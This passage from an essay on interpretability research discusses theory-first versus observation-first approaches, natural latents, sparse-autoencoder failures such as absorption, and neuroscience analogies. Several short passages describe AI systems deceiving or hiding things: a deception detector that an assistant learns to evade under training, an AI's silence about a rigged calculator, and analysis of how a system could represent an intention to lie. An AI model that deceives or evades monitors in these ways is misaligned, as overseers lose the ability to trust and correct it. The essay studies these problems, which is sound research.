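For minds, the equivalent is Benson-Tilsen's advice to watch one's own thinking and change it on purpose. Red wants this to produce principles that cover what determines a person's values and how someone keeps caring about the same things when their picture of the world changes. He stresses deliberate change because human minds are alike in many basic ways, and people rarely notice something that never varies.

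He gives the example of the old philosophical claim that space must be infinite. The claim is unreliable as physics, but he thinks it is good evidence about how people think. They may start with the space around their bodies and their experience of moving through it, and imagine that the same movement could always continue.

This method has a poor record, as Red partly admits. He says that phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the inside, had little success in the last century, partly because of its unscientific attitude. One critic, who said his own brain misleads him at every opportunity, asked Benson-Tilsen how a theory reached this way would get any feedback from reality. Benson-Tilsen answered that introspection is hard but still provides feedback, and that it differs little from careful philosophical argument.

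That answer seems too quick, because advice that works well for hash tables may lose its main advantage when people apply it to minds. When Green writes a bad program, it crashes or runs slowly, and Green finds out. But someone with a bad theory of her own thinking may never find out, because the theory will influence what she notices.

### Physics as an alien machine

Vaintrob, who says he agrees with perhaps half of the dialogue, replied with a parable. He argues that people have already reverse-engineered a very alien machine, the physical universe. Its waves and particles turned out not to be waves and particles in the ordinary sense, and even space and time were not what people had assumed. Physicists worked this out with a mixture of deep thought and ordinary science, but mostly by measuring things, patching their theories where they failed, and refining the patches.

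Vaintrob's main example is the old quantum theory, which nobody believed but which led to a much better theory. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts. Over the next 25 years physicists devised rules for which orbits an electron could occupy. Everyone admitted that the rules made no sense, but they agreed with many experiments. Then Werner Heisenberg took a table of numbers from this work and treated it as a matrix, a grid of numbers with its own rules of multiplication. He found that it gave a single explanation for many separate results. Vaintrob calls his version of this history somewhat cartoonish.

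The example is relevant to Red's worry about quick gains, because the physicists judged their rules by whether they improved predictions, and this took them towards quantum mechanics. Vaintrob thinks that the order of discovery matters surprisingly little in physics, and that people can start with waves or with particles and reach the same theory. He suggests that *renormalisation*, a set of methods for replacing a detailed theory with a simpler one that holds at a larger scale, may help to explain why. Many detailed theories turn into the same simple one, much as water and air obey the same equations of flow although their molecules differ. A physicist who has the small details wrong can therefore still get the large-scale theory right.

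Vaintrob has since tried to apply the idea to networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Maiti, Rosas and colleagues, 2026), a proposal he co-authored, argues that networks, like natural data, organise information at many scales, and that interpretability methods should track how features combine across scales. The proposal uses theory to direct inspection, but the theory is about scale and does not define a goal.

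One reader objected that physics is an easy case. Physicists can get almost unlimited data, run experiments directly on nature, and check answers easily, so they can start from nearly any assumptions and still reach the right answer. The reply was that researchers who study neural networks have even more of these advantages, though neural networks are messier and harder to describe with elegant mathematics.

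Simon, Kunin and colleagues make a similar case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They observe that researchers know the exact rule by which training changes a network's weights and can record everything inside the network. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. They compare deep learning today to the steam engine, which engineers built before thermodynamics existed to explain it.

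Abundant data only partly answers Benson-Tilsen, however, because his explorers can already see every cell of the machine's memory. Data makes bad ideas easy to reject, but his complaint is that nobody thinks of the right idea to test. Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of the training process and of coarse averages, which they compare to physics. They leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability, which they compare to biology, so their theory could succeed completely without identifying any one network's goal.

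Another reader suggested that physics could be understood because it is compositional, meaning that people who understand the parts can work out the whole. Biology and economics often aren't compositional. The reader quoted an example from game theory, in which each player is easy to understand alone because he picks whatever serves him best, but two such players together can be very hard to predict. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants only to pass on the same side as the other, knowing what both want does not determine which side they will choose.

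This seems the more serious objection, since the circuits approach depends on combining what is learned about small parts. Networks are at least partly compositional, as the curve detectors show. But a goal, if a network has one, may depend on the whole system, as the drivers' behaviour depends on both drivers.

Physicists have also had more time, with centuries to study a single universe whose laws did not change. Benson-Tilsen says that an investigation can be among the best available for solving a problem in 300 years but not for solving it in 30. The old quantum theory led to its replacement in 25 years, just within his shorter deadline, but it built on a great deal of earlier physics.

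### How far a neural network resembles the alien computer

The dialogue rules out using the screen and keyboard, a limit Red calls artificial. He says people should use a computer normally if they can, and that the same goes for minds. Researchers can choose a network's inputs and edit its internals while it runs, so it matters how much of the difficulty depends on the ban.

An observer who can experiment on the program can get most of the way to the idea of a hash table. Suppose she can add keys herself. While *a* is 3, she adds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, emptying the table each time. They go to slots 3, 6, 1, 1, 4, 7, 2, 2, 5, 0, 0, and then the sequence repeats. When the program restarts with *a* equal to 2, the slots are 2, 4, 6, 0, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, 0, and the sequence again repeats after eleven numbers. She now knows that a key's slot depends on the key, that the pattern repeats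 every eleven keys, and that some value in the program changes between runs. If she then moves 12 from slot 3 to an empty slot and asks for it, the program will look in slot 3, find nothing and report that 12 is missing. This tells her that the program calculates where a key should be and looks only there, instead of searching the table.

A reader suggested to Benson-Tilsen that one could use the screen to make the computer do simple arithmetic, then look for the matching activity in memory. He called this an interesting strategy but a bad one, and compared it to studying how people parse grammar, which he thinks reveals little about the core of how minds work. His objection is stronger for large, unfamiliar structures than for a hash table, where a few well-chosen inputs reveal the whole mechanism. Even full access to a system does not guarantee success, as neuroscientists found when they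 tried their usual methods on a simulated microprocessor.

Researchers can also talk to a language model, which learned from text that people wrote. The aliens in the story developed their computing separately, so the explorers have no reason to expect shared concepts. A language model had to predict how people write about wanting, planning and lying, so people may already have words for many of its internal distinctions. What it says about itself is weaker evidence, as Claude's silence about the rigged calculator suggests.

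Benson-Tilsen replies that familiar concepts are the easy ones. He predicts that interpretability applied to a real mind would produce some easy results and then stall. Methods that got further would look more and more like reflecting on one's own thinking, and even these would fail once the system was inventing ideas new to humanity. He also thinks that today's language models are not minds, and so are the wrong thing to study. This is a separate claim, which the story about the alien computer does not support.

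A comment on the dialogue offers a compromise that fits the history of science quite well. Naturalists before Darwin had no good theory, but they had worked out concepts such as species and life cycles, and Darwin would have had a much harder time without them. Benson-Tilsen did not dispute that such work helps, but he thinks it is too slow and would like most of the effort to go into questioning basic assumptions.

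The argument therefore gives most support to the mildest theory-first claim, that observation would work but slowly. Even this support depends on people lacking the right concept, being unable to experiment freely, and having some faster way to learn the concept elsewhere. Researchers can experiment freely on networks, and it is doubtful whether introspection is faster. The dialogue is also a thought experiment, so it cannot show how much slower observation would be.

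The example gives some support to the claim that observers will fail to recognise a goal when they find one. The novice and the expert see the same three numbers in the same slots, but only the expert knows what the numbers represent. Whether researchers are like the novice depends on how well the ordinary concept of a goal fits what is inside a network. The example does not support the impossibility claim, because Red never makes that claim.

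## How to decide which internal units carry meaning

The explorers in Benson-Tilsen's story could see every memory cell, but the data structure lay in a rule that connected many cells. Researchers studying a neural network also have to decide whether to treat neurons, directions in activation space, groups of weights or whole layers as its parts, and each choice gives a different list of parts to interpret. Philosophers call the set of things that a description recognises its *ontology*. Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers go wrong by choosing their ontology.

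### Bad units and apparent complexity

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth uses the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology" to say that a system has its own natural divisions, which researchers have to find. He illustrates it with a badly run project. A manager assigns one team to pile up rocks and another to test widgets, and decides that they need to consult each other only about office space. A tester then suggests paying someone to take away all the rocks, and testing the widgets with a giant resonator that will shake the whole building. Both ideas would interfere with the rock piling, but neither affects office space, so the manager approves them. The manager had divided the work without looking for its natural divisions.

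Wentworth says that researchers treat neurons, simple components of weight tables or directions in activation space as the units of a network because these are easy to measure. When such a unit turns out to be polysemantic, he blames the choice of unit. His example is someone who represents a network as a decision tree, a branching series of questions. The tree has to be enormous, so the modeller concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated, when the problem is the choice to use a tree.

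Wentworth's diagnosis, that networks look messy because we study them in the wrong units, fits neurons fairly well. The car feature that Olah and colleagues followed into a layer of dog neurons looks messy when studied neuron by neuron, but much less so when studied as a direction. The diagnosis is hard to refute, though, because Wentworth can answer any failure by saying that a better unit exists. Perhaps no choice of unit would make a network tidy. Wentworth once held a similar view about evolved systems, but a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon helped to change his mind. Random mutations can easily make almost any gene-regulating protein control any other, yet the control networks in real cells do not look random. This is a reason to keep looking for good units, though it doesn't show how to recognise one.

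### Definitions that survive optimisation

Wentworth wants a definition of a concept that still works when someone optimizes hard for it. His example of a failure is the Soviet nail factory. Planners get piles of useless thumbtacks if they judge the factory by the number of nails, and huge lumps of metal if they judge it by weight.

He does not conclude that definitions have to be exact. Suppose a stated objective V is always within ε of what people really want, U. Let *b* be the option that is best by U and *v* the option that is best by V. Then

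U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

so optimising V costs at most 2ε. The number of nails fails because it is a reasonable guide for ordinary factories and a terrible one for a factory that is trying to maximise it. Wentworth would therefore accept units that are only approximately monosemantic (standing for one thing each), as long as they stay that way in every situation that matters.

He thinks information theory already has a definition this strong. Engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio might design it so that the leak has zero correlation with those signals, but an eavesdropper could still learn something about them. Suppose the internal signal S is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the leak is L = S². The average of S is 0, and so is the average of S × L = S³. The covariance and the correlation are therefore zero, but an eavesdropper who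 measures L can tell whether S is 0.

But an eavesdropper who hears L = 0 knows that S is 0, and one who hears L = 1 knows that it isn't. *Mutual information* measures how much L reveals about S. It is the uncertainty about L minus the uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows S. Since S fixes L completely, nothing remains, and the mutual information is just the uncertainty about L:

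I(S; L) = ⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

The whole signal carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the leak reveals more than half of the information. If the engineers had required zero mutual information, the eavesdropper could not have learned anything about the signal from the leak, whatever method they used.

A detector for deceptive reasoning in an AI office assistant could fail the way correlation does. It might be right in every case its designers checked, but wrong once training rewarded the assistant for not setting it off. Mutual information is a sturdier definition than correlation, but that doesn't mean "goal" has an equally sturdy one. Its usefulness also depends on engineers listing the right signals to protect, so it doesn't settle which variables to measure.

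### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a criterion for that choice. A *latent* is a model variable that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die when people see only the rolls. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent Λ *natural* over several observable parts of the world, X₁ to Xₙ, if it meets two conditions.

The *mediation* condition requires the parts to be independent of one another for anyone who knows Λ:

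P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(xₙ | λ)

Whatever the parts have in common must therefore go through Λ. The *redundancy* condition requires that each part be enough to work out Λ without the others:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

In practice the match is seldom perfect, so the approximate version requires that H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every part Xⱼ, where H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xⱼ. The approximate version of mediation limits how far the true probabilities may depart from the product above.

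Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Take two small regions some distance apart, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in each. Measuring either region gives almost the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, X₁ gives almost no further information about X₂, so temperature also mediates between them.

Other descriptions of the gas fail one of the conditions. A description that gives only whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant, except very close to 20, but it does not mediate, because the two regions still share information about the exact temperature. The temperature together with the exact state of the first region does mediate, but it is not redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second region alone.

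The conditions matter because they guarantee that translation is possible. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two regions, and each uses a latent that mediates between the regions. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Bob's latent must carry everything the regions share, and that includes Alice's latent because either region alone determines it.

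Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latent comes with this guarantee. Bob might use the complete state of either the first region or the second as his latent, since each trivially mediates. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately, and the paper includes an example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves her with an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

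If AI systems and people both use natural latents, a researcher has some reason to expect that she can translate a system's concepts into her own. She would also have a test for units that does not depend on how easy they are to measure. But Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, which is reasonable for a gas. The right parts for a promise or an intention are less obvious, and some collections of parts have no natural latent. The paper gives theorems and worked examples but no experiment on a neural network. An investigator could not yet use the paper's results to decide between neurons and directions.

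### Starting from the world or from trained networks

Wentworth describes a similar gap. *The Plan − 2025 Update* sets out two routes to a theory of natural abstractions, the summaries that many different learners would come to use. The "territory-first" route is to study physical systems and work out why a particular summary suits them. In a gas, every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, until an observer can predict only what follows from the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This holds for a human and for a superintelligence, since neither knows the starting conditions perfectly.

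Natural latents come from the theory-first approach, and Wentworth lists questions they leave open. They indicate which information has to pass between parts of a system, but give much less guidance on how to represent it. They may identify the variables that belong in a law without giving the law. He also wants to know why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency charts, consist of boxes joined by lines.

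He thinks researchers taking the other route, the "mind-first" search for what trained networks have in common, will probably need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of possible solutions affects what a network learns. A commenter objects that the basic theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. Real training takes small steps from the current setting, and may never reach a solution made of a thousand pieces that are useless until all are in place.

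The commenter who accused Wentworth of leaping from a few examples to a general theory also objected that natural latents seemed to lump together a particular object, such as one rigid body, and a category, such as "tree", although linguists who study meaning distinguish the two from the start. Another commenter thinks asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for useful technologies, because a great many separate ideas contribute to both.

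Another objection is that people may find tidy summaries everywhere partly because they draw diagrams only of things that can be summarized tidily. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. Chemists run a simulation instead.

The gas is a favourable case for the same reason, since collisions wipe out nearly everything except the summary. A language model has to preserve a lot of detail to predict text, so there may be no short list of quantities that summarizes its activations as temperature summarizes a gas. The objection that there are too few cases therefore seems to me a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't affect the theorems. The objection would be much weaker if someone found a natural latent inside a trained network and used it to predict something that other methods had missed.

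### Splitting and absorption

Interpretability researchers thoroughly tested one choice of unit, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, each of which is a direction in activation space. Many researchers hoped these directions would be the features the network actually uses. Wentworth had already included such directions in his list of guesses in 2023.

A larger dictionary often replaces one entry with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an autoencoder with one entry for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. This split does little harm, since both entries are easy to recognise.

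*Absorption* is worse, because an entry that looks right fails in unexpected cases. Chanin and colleagues found an entry in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It responded to most of them but not to "short". Another entry, for the word "short", responded instead, and its direction included a little of the direction for "starts with S". Switching that entry off made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but it made no significant difference if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the entry.

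The penalty that makes autoencoders sparse can cause the entry for "starts with S" to be inactive on the word "short". Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, each with strength 1 whenever the word is "short". A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction uses both, for a total strength of 2. If a dictionary instead has an entry that points halfway between the two directions, that entry alone gives the same perfect copy with a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If the penalty rate λ is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.14, so training favours the combined entry.

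Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only with another, it showed absorption. They then tested hundreds of autoencoders trained on real language models and found absorption in every one. Changing the dictionary size or penalty strength did not seem to be enough to remove it.

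When an investigator is looking for a goal, the case an entry misses could be the one that matters. An entry might respond to most deceptive answers but not to a particular kind of fraud, because a narrower entry had absorbed it. She wouldn't know unless she already had another way to identify deceptive answers, just as Chanin and colleagues could check their entries against the spelling of each word.

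### Whether the dictionaries agree

If autoencoders found a network's real units, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights.

The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoders and decoders. They counted an entry as shared if it was paired with the same entry both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

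Dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries, while dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still appeared in no other dictionary. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the most similar available entry in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

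The 30% agreement depended on how the autoencoders were built and trained. Agreement was higher for smaller dictionaries, after longer training, and for the older design with the penalty on total strength. Earlier studies that used that design and smaller dictionaries had reported that more than 90% of entries were shared for GPT-2. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, while a researcher who wants the one true list of features would hope for it to rise.

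In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) defined the right, or *canonical*, set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with two experiments, mostly on GPT-2 Small.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, researchers added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructed the activations more accurately, the entry had supplied new information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and was now counting it twice. The researchers found both kinds of entry. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was missing information.

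To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary, treating each of its 49,152 directions as a data point. It described each direction with about four simpler ones on average. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of the simpler parts and asked which of five directions they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 directions, where guessing would give 20%.

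They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when one combined entry is active instead of two simple ones. In their example, a large dictionary for coloured shapes has a single entry for "blue square", although "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

The case against atomicity is weaker than it sounds, because the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions. Much of what makes the Einstein entry distinctive may be in the remainder. Besides, a natural unit can be divisible. People have a perfectly good concept of Einstein even though they can describe him as a German-born scientist. Wentworth's conditions concern how a concept relates to parts of the world, so an atomic list of directions would not automatically meet them.

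Together, the results support his complaint that sparse autoencoders impose units on a network, but not his further claim that the right units exist. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide activations. Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical units exist, suggest choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task. Both recommendations would be sensible even if there were no true list of units.

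### Whether the units are useful

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting when a user of a chat model wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, which used methods for tricking the model that did not appear in the training examples. They also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

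An ordinary probe, which reads all the activations, was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe that read the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse on the unfamiliar examples, so the copy had probably lost some of the relevant information.

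Smith and colleagues expected the dictionary to help, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful entries should be less able to rely on accidents of the training data. They say they don't know why it failed. The autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many other concepts. The dictionary did help them find a flaw in their data, where the harmful and harmless examples differed in details such as whether they ended in brackets.

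The team acknowledged that one task is weak evidence against a general method, and gave more weight to the number of other projects that had found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of probing in difficult settings, found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. The team reduced its work on autoencoders. In December 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, towards methods that researchers can check on measurable tasks.

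The comparison is also of limited use for finding goals, because the successful probe needed thousands of examples that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, and nobody has comparable labels for a goal. The dictionary was attractive mainly because it might turn up concepts nobody had thought to label.

### Changing the unit

Some researchers responded by looking at weights instead of activations. If one part of a network reacts to anything blue and another only to blue squares, a single list of activation features will suit one part better than the other. In January 2025 Lee Sharkey, one of Leask's co-authors, and several colleagues proposed *parameter decomposition*, which divides up the weights.

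Their method writes the network's complete list of weights W as a sum of components, each a list of the same length:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. If the method works, removing the others will hardly change the output. Training also favours components with a simple internal pattern. This follows minimum description length, a principle from information theory under which the best explanation is the one that takes the least space to write down. The first tests used small artificial networks with known mechanisms, and a revised version later in 2025 made the method more scalable and less sensitive to its settings. Success on such networks shows that the idea can work, but it is still unclear whether people could make sense of the components of a large language model.

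In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a different approach, training a network so that its units would be easier to read. They forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a chosen task did not need. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit had one part that detected a quotation mark, another that distinguished single from double, and a later step that copied the answer to the end.

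These circuits are among the clearest found in a language model. For a given size, however, the sparser models were less capable, and the researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable. The method also leaves Wentworth's question mostly unanswered, because it makes neurons better units in a new network but reveals much less about the units in models that companies already use. The researchers did report early attempts to connect the two kinds of model.

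Failed measurements seem to have prompted both lines of work. Sharkey and his colleagues pointed to the faults of sparse autoencoders, and the OpenAI project addressed polysemantic neurons, which Olah and colleagues had described years before. Parameter decomposition drew on theory because it needed a standard for a good explanation before anyone could write a training rule. But this was a general theory of description, and neither method relies on a theory of agency or on natural latents. The history so far supports the observers on one point, since they found the faults in their own units and changed them without first settling what an agent is. It is harder to say whether the new units are any closer to the ones Wentworth believes in, because neither method tests for that.

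## What brain research learned from mapping circuits

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether to start with observation or theory long before anyone trained a large language model. Some record from cells and trace connections, and expect an explanation to follow. Others think recordings won't mean much until researchers know what problem the brain is solving. Neuroscientists have tried both approaches on real brains, and in one case applied their usual methods to a machine that engineers already understood completely.

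### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr gave the best-known defence of starting from the problem a system solves. He distinguished three levels of explanation for anything that processes information. The *computational level* covers what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic level* covers the procedure it follows and how it represents the information. The *implementational level* covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

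He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left. For 89 + 12, it would add 9 and 2 to get 11, write 1, carry 1, and get 101. Or it might use binary, where the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. Either procedure could run on gears or on silicon. Someone who looked only at the physical parts of a decimal machine and a binary one would see different patterns and might not notice that both add.

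Marr chose addition because of how a shop should charge its customers, not because of how the cash register works. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and a free item should leave the bill unchanged. Addition meets both requirements, but multiplication fails the second because one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

Marr concluded that it is much easier to find an algorithm by analysing the problem than by examining neurons. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) quotes his remark that understanding perception through neurons is "like trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers". Early in his career, Marr had thought that the circuitry of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to correct movements, would show how it learns from errors. Later researchers made considerable progress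 on that question. But the paper points out that people use several ways of learning at once when they adapt a movement, and that psychologists separated these by varying the instructions and feedback, without looking at circuits.

He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by an AI system. At the computational level, a researcher would ask what counts as lying for such a system and when it could lie. At the algorithmic level, she would ask how it represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and at the implementational level, which parts of the system carry this out. They think most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and that the computational level is relatively underexplored. This is close to the theory-first complaint, although an account at Marr's computational level explains one task and is not a general theory of agents.

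### A microprocessor as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods would work on a system that was already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, which, along with a nearly identical chip, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had removed the 6502's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and all their connections. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

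Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. They knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the right parts. Those parts carry out the instruction, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers, and the processor then fetches the next one.

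The first analysis examined the chip's wiring, using a clustering algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers by their connections. It found sensible groups, including transistors that hold data and others that mostly reverse a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

Next they damaged the chip, as neuroscientists learn from brain injuries. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any one of 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. (The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

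Transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, so it would be wrong to label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" because breaking them stops only that game. For example, Donkey Kong might have to carry a 1 in some sum before it draws its first frame, while the other two games do not. Breaking the transistor that handles the carry would then stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor's job is arithmetic. Ablation in a neural network carries the same risk of mislabelling. If removing a component makes an AI office assistant stop flattering people, the component may still not be specialised for flattery.

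Neuroscientists also measure *tuning*, which is how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and compared the firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they displayed is directly related to it. The tuning probably reflected different stages of the game.

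They then looked at transistors in groups. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but treating the transistors as independent gave poor predictions of the group's joint activity. Suppose two switches turn on at random and a third turns on only when exactly one of the first two is on. Every pair is uncorrelated, but any two switches determine the third. The average activity of whole regions of the chip also looked much like brain recordings, with rhythms that differed between regions. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation, though a neuroscientist might take them as a clue to how regions communicate.

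Another method, *Granger causality*, tests whether the past of one signal helps to forecast another. If a forecast of Y from its own past has an error variance of 4, and adding the past of X reduces this to 2, the measure is ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69, and the researcher draws an arrow from X to Y. The same test would also lead to an arrow from a falling barometer to rain, although the barometer doesn't cause the rain. On the chip, the method correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, it also detected communication between two halves of the decoder, which work independently, and when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

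Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns, whose strengths could not be negative. They chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the patterns with 25 known signals, some matched the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but explained little about how the chip computes. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, so an accurate label on a dictionary entry may also explain little about the network's algorithm.

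### What the chip experiment supports

Jonas and Kording say that better theories "could most obviously have helped". If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Suppose a researcher can control two inputs to a small part of the chip and watch its two outputs:

| Inputs | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
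| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer who doesn't know binary arithmetic sees two unrelated rules, one that turns an output on when both inputs are on and one that turns the other output on when exactly one input is. If she knows binary, she can read the two outputs together as the number of inputs that are on, since 10 is binary for two. This supports the claim that observers may fail to recognise what they are observing.

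The experiment also supports the case for better observation. Jonas and Kording say that damaging the chip would have been much more informative if they could also have controlled the program it was running. They restricted themselves to whole games because neuroscientists usually study an animal that is doing many things at once. Interpretability researchers don't have that restriction, and as with the hash table, a few well-chosen inputs can reveal more than a long recording.

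Jonas and Kording's verdict also calls for caution because they had no numerical score for understanding and relied on their judgement that the results fell well short of a textbook account. They warn against generalising from a processor to a brain, since a small team designed the chip, whereas the brain evolved. They blame current neuroscience approaches and do not claim that a neuroscientist could never understand a processor.

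### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They think that even a complete record of every transistor during a real game, analysed with much better algorithms, would give no meaningful insight, because the researcher would have no hypothesis about what the chip was for. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip produces that behaviour.

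They argue that behaviours and circuits do not match one to one. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can take part in several. Some behaviours also exist only at a larger scale. For example, a flock of birds moves as it does partly because each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours, a rule that dissecting a bird would not reveal.

They also object to loose language. A paper might report that silencing a circuit stops a behaviour and then add that the circuit is "involved in" the behaviour, which only restates the result. They give the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so. Some researchers concluded that these neurons enable the monkey to understand the other's intention, without separately testing whether the monkey understands it. Interpretability researchers could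 make the same mistake with a feature they have labelled "deception".

Their positive examples include Parkinson's disease, in which patients move slowly after losing cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The cell loss explains when the slowness appears but not why a lack of dopamine causes slowness in particular. Experiments suggested that patients had unconsciously become less willing to put effort into moving fast. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity tracked how vigorously the mice moved. Suppressing those cells made the movements less vigorous.

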